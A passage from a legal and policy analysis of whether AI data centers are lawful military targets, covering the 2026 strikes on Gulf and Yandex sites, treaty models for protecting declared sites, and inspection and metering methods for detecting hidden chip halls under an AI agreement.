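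Under the broader reading, an enemy could argue that almost any frontier AI data center meets the first part of the test. Alcala and Nasu warn against presuming that such sites are targets, and they would still require an attack to offer a definite military advantage. Even so, the narrower reading seems better, because any large data center could do military work, and under the broader reading the first part of the test would exclude very little.

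### When other sites can take over the work

The advantage from an attack must be concrete and military. According to the Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law*, the legal scholar Michael Schmitt does not count economic or psychological gains, including general pressure on an enemy to give up. He also insists that attackers judge each target individually. An army's use of one Amazon data center to run its software does not make Amazon's other data centers military objectives.

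Suppose an army runs a program at three commercial data centers, any one of which could handle all the work. Alcala and Nasu think destroying one might not offer a definite military advantage, because the army would lose little. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, argues instead that an attacker should assess the advantage without considering backups. Just Security holds that there is still a definite advantage, but a small one, so it can justify less harm to civilians.

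Dispersal might therefore give a site some legal as well as physical protection. But an army that moves its work from one data center to twenty may turn all twenty into military objectives, along with whatever civilian work they do.

### Doubt, civilian harm and the choice of weapon

An attacker has to decide whether a site is military or civilian before firing at it. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must treat the site as civilian, and the US manual contains a similar presumption. No rule specifies how certain a commander must be. Just Security suggests that the required certainty depends on factors such as the value of the target and how many civilians a mistake would harm.

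Even a military objective may be off limits because of proportionality. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Say an army uses 5% of the servers in a building, and hospitals and shops use the rest. Under the dominant view, the whole building is a military objective, but there are two views on how to treat the other 95% of the servers:

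- The United States and Israel don't count damage to civilian parts of an object that an attacker can't hit separately. They would still count harm to people inside and to neighboring buildings.
- The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts the civilian servers too, so a small military use might not justify destroying the building.

Both views count some indirect harm. If losing the data center would foreseeably cut off medical services and make patients sicker, the attacker has to consider that. Inconvenience, such as being unable to check a bank balance, doesn't count. But an attacker may have little idea which services a building supports, and The Intercept quotes the lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz as saying that cloud systems are often opaque even to their providers.

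Moffet and Travers (2026) argue in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that bombing a shared data center may be indiscriminate because a missile can't pick out the military servers. They rely partly on a rule for cyberattacks, but unlike a bomber, a hacker can often choose which servers to attack. If the building is a military objective, aiming at it isn't indiscriminate merely because civilians use it too. Their concern fits better under the proportionality rule, at least on the ICRC's view.

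The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. In the ICRC's view, if a cyberattack could block the army's access to its data just as well as a missile, the attacker should use the cyberattack. If one wing of the data center holds all the military servers and a weapon can hit that wing alone, the attacker should aim there.

### Iran's reason for the March 2026 strikes

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards carried out the strikes in the UAE and Bahrain "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities, according to Just Security. The Intercept quotes a translation that has "highlight" instead of "identify".

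If Iran attacked the data centers to identify what they did, it broke the law, because an attacker must establish that before attacking. The word "highlight" suggests that Iran thought it already knew. That would be a stronger legal position, but drawing attention to a military role isn't a military advantage. Iran would still need evidence that destroying these particular buildings would hinder its enemies' operations. Its commanders may have had better reasons than the one given on television, but they haven't published any such evidence.

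Whether any army used the sites is not publicly known. Amazon is a major Pentagon contractor, but the United States generally requires cloud companies to store its military data on American soil or at its own bases unless an official authorizes otherwise. Just Security therefore considers the Gulf sites less likely to have stored military data than to have run AI for the military, since running it there would reduce delays for nearby forces.

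The published analyses reach different conclusions:

- Just Security says that the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no current or almost certain future military use, but that there isn't enough public information for a definitive judgment.
- ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) sees a serious case for treating a data center as a military objective if it materially supports military AI, but says the public record doesn't establish that these strikes were lawful.
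- Moffet and Travers call the strikes likely war crimes, since no public information supports Iran's claim.
- SMEX, a digital rights organization, holds that data centers should not be considered lawful targets. But it also urges governments and companies to take precautions so that they don't become lawful targets, which implies that they could.

The strikes look unlawful on the available evidence, because a site is presumed civilian when there is doubt, and Iran has not shown what resolved that doubt. To establish a war crime, a prosecutor would also have to prove that those responsible intentionally attacked civilian objects, and a sincere belief that the US military was using the sites could be a defense. The Bahrain case is even less clear because a nearby explosion caused the damage. If the drone was aimed at something else, the data center was collateral damage, and the main legal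 issues would be proportionality and precautions.

Iran may also have sought gains that the law doesn't count as military advantages. Georgia Tech suggests that the attacks may have been part of an effort to punish the UAE for its ties with the United States. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* says they fit an Iranian aim of imposing economic costs, although it also mentions using up air defenses, which is a military gain. On 11 March the Iranian news agency Tasnim listed dozens of facilities in the region as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", but such a list can't replace an assessment of each site.

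Ukraine struck three Yandex data centers in October 2026 to disrupt Russian military planning and communications, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia*, which relays reporting by Politico. Joseph Jarnacki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, thought the strikes probably violated the law of armed conflict. Kubo Mačák, an expert on that law, said that storing military intelligence or running military AI could make a data center a lawful target, but hosting propaganda accounts would not be enough.

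In *Data Center Strikes*, Russi quotes a senior official familiar with the operation, who said Ukraine also wanted to show that "both sides can play in this game". Retaliation doesn't help the legal case, because Additional Protocol I, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Yandex's data centers are therefore lawful targets only if they pass the two-part test themselves, regardless of Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers.

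### Keeping military computing away from civilians

Article 58 of the protocol also places duties on the defender. It requires states, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas and to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. States make most of these choices before any war. In *Before the fighting begins* (2026), the ICRC urges governments to plan military objectives with civilian protection in mind. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) applies the same concern to the peacetime siting and protection of data centers.

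The best precaution is to keep military work out of civilian data centers. South Korea built a separate defense data center, and a North Korean attack on it in 2017 didn't affect civilian services. An army that needs a commercial provider could use a separate building, or self-contained modules like those Amazon makes for the Pentagon. If neither is possible, it could at least avoid sites that serve hospitals or banks.

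Moffet and Travers argue that states must physically separate military data centers from civilian ones. UNIDIR treats this as an open question, and the qualifier "as far as feasible" leaves room for doubt about when separation is required. Israel, for example, says commercial clouds give it computing power that government data centers can't provide. A defender that mixes the two may break its own obligations, but the attacker must still follow the rules on proportionality and precautions.

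Article 58 therefore supports the remote siting that "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends as part of MAIM, at least for data centers with military uses. It fits less well with dispersal. Twenty small military sites in city warehouses might survive better than one in the desert, but they would put many more civilians near a target.

### Does burial or armor change a site's status?

Thick concrete doesn't turn a civilian data center into a military objective, because the concrete makes no contribution to military action. Burying a military data center doesn't protect it legally either, so an enemy with a suitable weapon may attack it underground as lawfully as on the surface.

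An enemy might still take armor such as blast doors as a sign that an army plans to move in, though any commercial owner in the Gulf now has good reason to want it. If inspectors had confirmed that the site did only civilian work, an attack would be even harder to justify, but on Alcala and Nasu's reading the enemy could still cite possible future military use.

Physical protection also changes the likely harm to civilians. Burial can shield technicians and civilian servers, so it may count as one of the defender's precautions. But an attacker may respond with heavier bombs, which endanger more of the neighborhood, or aim at the data center's substation instead. If that substation also supplies a town, the attacker has to assess it as a separate target and consider the effects on the town.

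Air defense has a more direct legal effect. The UAE is considering interceptors for its new sites. An army's interceptor battery is a military objective by nature, so placing one beside a civilian data center protects the building from drones but also puts a lawful target next to it.

Hiding a site is generally legal in war. The protocol permits camouflage, decoys and misinformation as ruses, though a state may not misuse protective signs such as the red cross. A government could therefore obey the law of armed conflict while breaking an AI agreement that bans concealment.

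### Dams and nuclear power stations

States could go beyond these general rules and give declared AI sites special protection. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I does this for dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. It forbids attacks on them, even when they are military objectives, if an attack might release water or radiation and cause severe losses among civilians.

A nuclear power station loses this protection only if it supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. The conditions for dams and dykes are similar, but the structure must also be used for something beyond its normal function. Owners may install weapons solely to defend these works, and an enemy may not attack the weapons if they serve only that purpose. A treaty could copy this clause to solve the problem with interceptors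 at data centers.

Compliance with Article 56 has been poor. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I, yet Russian forces attacked and seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in March 2022, and fighting has damaged the site and its power lines several times since. The Kakhovka dam collapsed in June 2023 while under Russian control. Ukraine and many outside experts said Russia blew it up, which Russia denied. The United States doesn't accept Article 56 as customary law, and the ICRC's version of the customary rule is weaker, requiring only that attackers take particular care.

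Article 56 doesn't cover enrichment plants, so it didn't protect Fordow. Data centers fit it even less well, because bombing one might start a diesel fire but wouldn't flood a valley or spread radiation. States that wanted to protect AI sites would need a different justification, such as keeping inspections going or preventing a crisis.

### Cultural property on an international list

A 1999 protocol to the Hague Convention on cultural property offers "enhanced protection" to sites that meet three conditions. The site must be of the greatest importance to humanity, its country's laws must give it the highest level of protection, and the state that controls it must declare that it won't use the site for military purposes or to shield military sites. A committee of twelve states decides which sites to list.

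If an army uses the site anyway, the site loses its protection for as long as that use makes it a military objective. Even then, an enemy may attack only if there is no other feasible way to end the use. The highest operational level of command must order the attack, after a warning and a reasonable time to stop the use, unless immediate self-defense makes these steps impossible. The committee can also suspend or cancel the listing.

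This model would be the easiest of the four to adapt to a declared data center, because it depends on a promise about use and gives the owner a chance to correct a violation. The warning would work less well for computing, because an operator could quickly move military work to another protected site and the enemy would have to start again. Many AI companies also sell to armed forces, so they would need to keep their military work at unlisted sites.

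A listing hasn't guaranteed safety. In 2023 the committee gave provisional enhanced protection to twenty Ukrainian sites, including Derzhprom, a 1920s office complex in Kharkiv. A Russian bomb badly damaged the complex in October 2024. Russia, the United States and China never joined the 1999 protocol, so the three states with the most influence over an AI agreement have not accepted this model even for cultural sites.

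### India and Pakistan's lists of nuclear sites

India and Pakistan signed an agreement in December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and it took effect in January 1991. Each promises not to undertake, encourage or take part in any action aimed at damaging the other's reactors, enrichment plants or other nuclear facilities. On 1 January every year, they exchange lists giving each site's latitude and longitude, but they don't make the lists public.

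The agreement doesn't require the sites to be peaceful and has no clause on how a site loses protection. It also has no inspectors, so each government decides what to declare. When the governments first exchanged lists in 1992, each reportedly left out an enrichment plant. Such omissions are the main weakness of an unverified list, although a government that omits a site also gives up a clear claim to protection for it.

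India and Pakistan have exchanged lists every year since, including after the 1999 Kargil war and their four-day conflict in May 2025. Neither is known to have attacked a listed site. This is the best record of the four models, but the agreement may explain only part of it. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and radiation from a bombed reactor could cross the border, so they had good reasons for restraint even without the agreement.

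The United States and China could exchange coordinates in the same way, but neither side could learn from a list alone what the other's data centers were doing. If they also copied the ban on attacks, they would have to give up the threats that MAIM relies on.

### IAEA resolutions on safeguarded plants

After the Osirak attack in 1981, the IAEA's member states began passing resolutions against attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities. A 1990 resolution says that the UN Security Council would have to act immediately if a safeguarded facility were attacked. This links protection to inspection, which the drafters of an AI agreement might also want to do.

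However, the resolutions aren't binding, and they don't specify who decides whether a facility has stopped being peaceful, so an attacker can claim that it has. The United States bombed a safeguarded research reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, in January 1991, months after the 1990 resolution. Fordow was under inspection until the attacks of June 2025 began. In September 2025 Iran proposed a new resolution against such attacks, with support from Russia and China, but withdrew it under American pressure before a vote.

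Inspections have therefore done little to protect plants from a powerful state that distrusts their owner, although they may have prevented an unknown number of attacks.

### Preventive strikes in peacetime

An attack has to satisfy both the targeting tests, which all concern how a state may fight, and the UN Charter, which determines whether it may use force at all. A strike on a valid military target can therefore still be illegal aggression, and a state acting in self-defense can still commit war crimes.

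Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against each other. The main exceptions are authorization by the Security Council and self-defense under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs". Many states and lawyers also accept self-defense against an attack that is about to happen. Far fewer accept a preventive strike against a danger that might develop later.

Training a powerful AI model is not an armed attack, so bombing a rival's data center to stop the training would almost certainly violate the UN Charter. Even threatening to bomb it might, which is a legal problem for the last steps of MAIM's escalation. The closest precedent is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor. Israel claimed self-defense because it expected Iraq to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

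Some governments have argued for a looser standard, under which a state may use its last opportunity to prevent an attack even if it isn't hours away. Supporters of MAIM could say that superintelligence fits this reasoning, since a victim might have no chance to respond once a rival had it. But the state striking first would still need good evidence that the rival intended to use the system for an armed attack, and even a very large training run doesn't show that.

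Recent practice has weakened the Osirak precedent somewhat. The United States told the Security Council that its June 2025 strikes on Iran were collective self-defense alongside Israel. Many international lawyers rejected this claim because they saw no imminent Iranian nuclear attack, but the council couldn't condemn the strikes because the United States could veto any resolution.

The law on covert sabotage is less clear. Most lawyers would probably consider a cyberattack a use of force if it physically wrecked a cooling plant. A cyberattack that only corrupted a model might instead violate the rule against interfering in another state's affairs, and governments disagree about which cyberattacks count as a use of force.

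Members of an AI agreement might consent in advance to some enforcement on their own territory, though it would be disputed whether they could later withdraw that consent. The agreement would not bind a country that stayed out, so it could not by itself authorize air strikes there. Without a case for self-defense, bombing that country's data center would require approval from the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto.

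A first strike by one state on another starts an armed conflict, so the targeting tests apply to that strike too. Just Security makes this point about the UAE and Bahrain, which were not at war with Iran until Iran attacked them. A state that bombed a rival's AI laboratory to prevent superintelligence would have to show that the laboratory was a military objective at the time of the strike. If the laboratory was doing no military work and had no firm plans for any, the strike would probably fail that test.

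## Rules that could separate protection from concealment

The law of armed conflict lets a state bury or hide its data centers. An AI agreement that allowed states to protect data centers but not hide them would need its own rule to distinguish the two, and existing drafts contain little on this.

### What existing drafts say about siting

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and listed only one that would make states gather their chips in monitored facilities. That proposal is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed.

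Under Article V of the draft, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They draw 16 to 24 kW, hundreds of times less than the 10 MW at which satellites reliably detect a data center. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters below about 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. They would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians and domestic police.

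Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same job. The last condition covers chips that train a model together over slower links, as in Google's distributed training run, which needed only 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

Governments would have 120 days to gather their chips and submit a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers, which they would then update every 90 days. They would have to announce most chip transfers 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership, but some smaller clusters would have to move.

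Two clauses in the draft restrict more directly where clusters can be located. Inspectors might have to be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A government also could not spread its chips over so many places that it became "infeasible to monitor all locations", and the coalition's technical body could order the government to consolidate them further. The draft doesn't set a maximum number of locations.

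The draft's first fourteen articles don't mention hardening or burial, but they repeat SALT I's ban on deliberate concealment that impedes national technical means. A data center under a mountain would therefore comply if its government declared it and inspectors could reach it and monitor the chips. The chip rules would not cover an empty tunnel.

The draft's enforcement would work better against exposed sites, though. Scher and colleagues write that consolidated chips are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. Article XII lets a party take "protective actions" against anyone it has credible evidence is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These include sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military attack, and the other parties would agree not to treat a justified action as aggression. Digging a tunnel for declared chips isn't by itself credible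 evidence of such an attempt, but a finished tunnel makes a military attack less likely to work, and the draft doesn't resolve this problem.

The draft allows challenge inspections of suspected hidden sites, up to 20 a year in each country. Once an inspection is approved, the host has 24 hours to grant access, and officials may check people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But the coalition's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could apparently veto an inspection of its own territory.

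*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion draft on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It*, has similar chip limits but avoids this veto by letting a majority of a 15-member council approve a challenge inspection. A majority vote would work much better for a suspicious tunnel, although the United States or China might refuse to join on those terms.

### How inspectors look for hidden rooms

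Even after a government declares a tunnel, other states may worry that it contains an undeclared hall. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing design information verification from the IAEA. Inspectors compare a facility's plans with the building, including during construction, to check for hidden rooms or pipes. In a data center, they would look mainly for space that could hold undeclared chips.

Ten thousand H100-equivalents fit into about 2,000 m², so a hidden hall with a 10 m ceiling would take up about 20,000 m³. The declared halls of a 100 MW tunnel might take up 400,000 m³, in which case the hidden hall would add only 5%.

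Measuring the heap of excavated rock probably wouldn't reveal the hidden hall. If broken rock takes up 40 to 60% more space than solid rock, the heap would be 560,000 to 640,000 m³ without the hidden hall and 588,000 to 672,000 m³ with it. A heap of 600,000 m³ would be consistent with either.

Inspectors inside the tunnel can measure the halls precisely with laser scanners, but the scanners can't detect what is behind a finished wall. Inspectors therefore have to visit while builders are still digging, before concrete or cladding covers the rock. They also have to return, because a crew could open a wall and dig further after the data center starts operating.

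Baker and colleagues class design checks as a supplement to stronger methods. They can't show what the chips are computing, and they don't help with a building that nobody has declared. But trying to evade them could expose a violation in other ways. A secret hall needs engineers, tunnelers and electricians, and any of them might talk to an inspector or a foreign intelligence service.

### Judging the owner's purpose

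An agreement could define concealment by the owner's intent. The wording for this rule and the next four is illustrative.

> *Illustrative wording:* No party shall take measures whose purpose is to hide AI chips or their use from the other parties.

A rule against deliberate concealment requires the accuser to prove intent, as under SALT I, perhaps with a whistleblower's account or an intercepted order. Its advantages are that it covers tricks nobody foresaw and that an owner who accidentally blocks a satellite's view doesn't violate it.

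A rule based on the owner's motive fails when the owner has two. A government may bury a data center because it fears missiles and also be glad that its rivals can't see inside. If it declares only the fear of missiles, the other parties have little evidence of the second motive. The American shelters over Minuteman silos caused years of argument for much the same reason.

### Judging the effect on verification

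An agreement could include the rule, "No party shall take measures that prevent the other parties from verifying the number, location or permitted use of AI chips, whatever the purpose of those measures."

If a rule judges a measure by its effect, the accuser has to prove only that the measure made verification harder, not that it was intended to. SALT II eventually applied this kind of rule to shelters over missile silos.

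A rule against concealment must specify which methods of checking it recognizes, because even an ordinary data center's roof hides the chips from satellites. If the rule recognizes only satellites, a declared tunnel breaks it no matter how often inspectors visit. If it also recognizes inspections, the same tunnel may comply, because an inspector with a list of serial numbers can count chips far more accurately than an analyst counting cooling fans in satellite images.

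The parties could reduce arguments by setting a standard for how much a measure may affect verification. For example, a measure might count as impeding verification if inspectors could no longer establish the number of chips at a site to within 2%, or 2,000 chips at a site with 100,000. The standard would need a separate test for what the chips were doing, which is harder to write because methods for checking chip use are still immature.

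This rule also has a drawback for the accuser, because a government that complains about losing sight of something has to reveal at least roughly what it could see before.

### Requiring declaration and access

> *Illustrative wording:* A party may harden, bury or disperse its AI data centers if it declares each site before construction begins and admits inspectors during construction and operation.

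Most violations of this rule are easy to prove. If a government's notice arrived on 1 June and satellite images show digging on 1 March, the notice was late. If inspectors find 10,000 chips in a building that is not on the register, the owner has broken the rule, whether or not the building was camouflaged. Refusing to admit inspectors also breaks the rule.

The agreement could also require governments to answer concerns quickly. The MIRI draft gives a government five days to explain something that worries another party. The United States took about four years to accept the Soviet explanation for the silos that turned out to be launch-control centers.

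The rule depends on other states finding undeclared sites. Existing tunnels are another problem, because inspectors couldn't watch builders dig them. Their owners would have to declare them when the agreement took effect and let inspectors survey them, perhaps by drilling through suspicious walls. A government can also declare a site, admit inspectors for years and then shut them out, as Iran did after the 2025 attacks.

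Not every delay or refusal would justify harsh penalties. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in stages, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to focused investigations, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties.

### Banning fortification

> *Illustrative wording:* No party shall build underground space for AI chips, or give an AI data center walls or a roof designed to withstand weapons.

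Supporters of MAIM favor a rule like this because it keeps data centers vulnerable. Inspectors would have to prove either that a hall is underground, which is easy, or that its walls are designed to withstand weapons, which is often hard because thick concrete also protects against storms.

The ban also does little against concealment, though it makes sense if the aim is to preserve the threat of attack. A government could put 3,000 undeclared chips in an ordinary warehouse with thin walls without breaking it. The ban would also forbid protection that hides nothing, such as the UAE shielding a fully inspected data center from Iranian drones.

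### Limiting depth or the number of sites

> *Illustrative wording:* No party shall place AI chips under more than 10 m of soil or rock, or in more than 30 sites.

Inspectors can prove most violations at declared sites by measuring and counting. But a depth limit helps attackers much more than it helps verifiers, because a satellite can't see into a hall under 5 m of rock any better than one under 50 m. The limit could also become obsolete if an attacker developed better bombs.

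Limiting the number of sites helps inspectors. By the earlier estimate, one team can visit ten sites four times a year, so three teams could cover 30. Under a 30-site limit, a country with 3 GW of AI computing would also have to use sites averaging at least 100 MW, which satellites can easily see.

A site is hard to define. An owner could count five buildings on one campus as one site, or do the same with connected buildings several kilometers apart. A small country might never reach 30 sites, while the United States could quickly exceed that number. A minimum size of, say, 20 MW for large AI developers might work better, because it would keep sites visible without limiting how many a growing industry could build. The MIRI draft instead lets inspectors decide when there are too many sites, which is more flexible but gives owners less certainty before they build.

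### How the rules would treat six cases

The table assumes that the tunnels are under 50 m of rock and that the twenty sites have a capacity of 50 MW each. The temporary roof covers a declared construction site for several months. The decoys have heaters and cooling fans but no chips.

| Case | Purpose | Effect on verification | Declaration and access | Ban on fortification | Limits of 10 m and 30 sites |
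|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blast walls | Allowed | Allowed if cooling and power equipment stay visible | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Covered construction site | Allowed if the roof is for weather | Forbidden unless inspectors can see underneath | Allowed if inspectors can enter | Allowed | Allowed |
| Declared data center in a tunnel | Allowed if the aim is protection | Allowed if inspections replace the lost satellite view | Allowed with notice before digging | Forbidden | Forbidden |
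| Twenty declared sites | Allowed | Allowed if there are enough inspectors | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Empty reserve tunnels | Allowed unless the owner plans to hide chips there | Allowed if inspectors can confirm they are empty | Allowed with repeated visits | Forbidden | Allowed until chips move in |
| Decoys | Depends on whom the owner wants to fool | Forbidden unless inspectors can identify them | Allowed if the owner identifies them to inspectors | Allowed | Allowed, since they hold no chips |

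The ban on fortification forbids blast walls, which hide very little, and allows decoys, which are meant to deceive sensors. An inspector would want nearly the opposite. The purpose test has a different weakness, since it allows almost everything unless someone finds evidence of bad intent.

Repeated visits matter because owners could move servers into reserve tunnels between inspections. The MIRI draft lets a government move chips in an emergency and notify the coalition as soon as practicable, so after a missile strike an owner could move its surviving servers into a reserve tunnel without waiting 14 days. Inspectors would then need to check the serial numbers of the servers that arrived and find out what happened to the rest. Under the draft, broken chips already count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, which should discourage owners from reporting working chips as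 destroyed.

The declaration-and-access rule handles these cases best because it lets governments protect their sites and gives inspectors a specific right to check them. Adding the effect test would improve it, since that test can cover things nobody thought to list, such as a camouflage net over a cooling yard. A minimum size for sites would help with dispersal. The purpose test might still help decide how severely to punish a violation, since an honest mistake deserves a milder response than a planned deception.

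### A tunnel from first notice to metering

Suppose a government wants to build a 100 MW data center in four halls under a mountain. It plans to install 70,000 H100-equivalents and cool them with river water.

A government should give notice of an underground data center when it approves the project, before digging starts. Tying the deadline to the arrival of chips would repeat the flaw in the original rule that Iran relied on at Fordow. The MIRI draft has this flaw because it requires 14 days' notice for moving chips but no separate notice for construction. Under that draft, a government could spend four years digging and first report the tunnel two weeks before the servers arrived. The notice should include the size of the halls, the entrances, the maximum power and the route of the cooling water.

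Early notice also reveals the tunnel when it is easiest to destroy. The other parties could promise not to attack a declared site under construction as long as inspectors had access, which would give the owner more reason to report the site on time.

Once digging starts, the chance of detecting a hidden hall depends heavily on how often inspectors visit. At the rate assumed earlier, 600 m³ of rock a day from one tunnel face, a crew could dig a 20,000 m³ hall in about 33 days. Inspectors who came every three months could easily miss it. If they made surprise visits about once a month, they would have a good chance of catching the crew at work or finding a freshly sealed wall.

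Inspectors could also weigh the trucks at the entrances. Under the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving certain missile facilities, as Scher and colleagues describe. The four declared halls would produce about 1.08 million tonnes of rock, or 43,200 truckloads of 25 tonnes each. The hidden hall would add 54,000 tonnes, or 2,160 truckloads. Weighing works better than measuring the heap, because breaking rock changes its volume but not its weight. The owner could still leave the extra rock inside the mountain, but only by filling a declared space that inspectors expect to find empty.

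The most important visit comes when the halls are finished but still empty. Inspectors can walk every tunnel, scan the walls, and compare the scans with the plans and with earlier scans. They should also trace each pipe and cable, since a hidden hall needs power and cooling. They should put seals on any side tunnels the owner doesn't need. They can then record the serial number of each chip as it comes through the entrance. Cameras and a few seismic sensors could help detect new digging between visits.

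When the data center starts running, meters at the entrances, or portals, can compare the electricity going in with the heat coming out. The two should match after allowing for small losses. For water cooling, rearranging the earlier formula gives:

heat removed (MW) = 4.2 × water flow (m³ per second) × temperature rise (°C)

If 2.4 m³ of water flows through each second and warms by 10°C, it removes about 101 MW of heat, which fits an electricity reading of 100 MW. If the water warms by 11.1°C, it removes about 112 MW, and the extra 12 MW must come from a source that the electricity meters don't cover, possibly generators inside the mountain or a second cable.

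A more careful cheat could keep the total at 100 MW by running the declared chips more slowly and giving the spare power to hidden ones. Inspectors could catch this with meters on the server racks. Suppose the racks should use 88 MW and the pumps, fans and lights 12 MW. If the rack meters add up to only 76 MW while the main meter still reads 100 MW, the other 24 MW is 12 MW more than the pumps, fans and lights should use. Baker and colleagues propose a finer check that compares the power chips use with the power their declared work should need. They warn that nobody has fully solved the technical problems.

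The portal meters aren't precise enough to enforce MIRI's limit of 16 chips. If the flow meter can be wrong by 2% and the temperature measurement by 1%, the heat reading can be wrong by about 3 MW. That is enough power to run 2,000 to 3,000 H100-equivalents, over a hundred times the limit. The meters also can't detect a hidden hall with its own power cable and cooling pipe, so they can't replace the design checks.

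Inspectors may have to leave during a war. The MIRI draft requires operators to switch off chips when the available methods can't give enough assurance about how they are used, and someone has to verify that they stay off. A tunnel suits this rule fairly well. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to all the chips in one facility from a single point, and other states could watch the cooling equipment or the water outlet for signs of a restart. But a government at war would probably want its AI more than ever, so it might break this rule when the other parties most needed it to comply.

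### Inspection data can also guide an attack

The scans that rule out a hidden hall also show where the real halls are. A bomb like the one in the earlier burial example has to land within 40 m of its target horizontally, so each bomb covers about 5,000 m². An attacker with an accurate floor plan may need only one bomb to hit the main pump room, but one that knows only that the room is somewhere in a square 400 m on each side needs at least 32 to cover the whole area.

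Baker and colleagues recognize that an adversary could use declarations to choose military targets. They answer that the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of their nuclear bases despite the same danger, and that states could reduce the risk through deterrence and shielding. This answer is convincing for the locations of large sites, which satellites can usually find anyway, but weaker for floor plans and for countries such as the UAE that can't threaten nuclear retaliation.

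Under the MIRI draft, inspectors on challenge inspections are to protect sensitive information and pass on only what is relevant. But the draft also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, including inspection results, without filtering. It also authorizes its parties to attack data centers in some circumstances. A government deciding whether to let inspectors scan its tunnel would therefore have good reason to assume that the scan would reach military planners.

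An agreement could limit what information leaves the site. Inspectors might keep the scans in a sealed safe in the tunnel and report only that the halls matched the plans. The meters could send out totals without showing the routes of pipes and cables. The MIRI draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, which might also help. Removing the coordinates from a floor plan would give little protection, because an attacker could match its entrances to those in a satellite image.

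The drawback of these precautions is that the United States and China would each have to trust conclusions they couldn't check for themselves. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to insist on their own analysis, which is why their draft provides for so much sharing. A compromise might let each country's own inspectors examine the scans inside the tunnel without taking copies home.

Stronger protection can make openness less dangerous. If a pump room is too deep for a bomb to damage, even a perfect floor plan won't help an attacker destroy it with one. The plan could still reveal a ventilation shaft or a cooling pipe, but the chips would be fairly safe. The owner of a deep tunnel can therefore safely show inspectors more than the owner of a shallow one can. A depth limit or a ban on fortification would take away that safety and give owners another reason to keep inspectors out.
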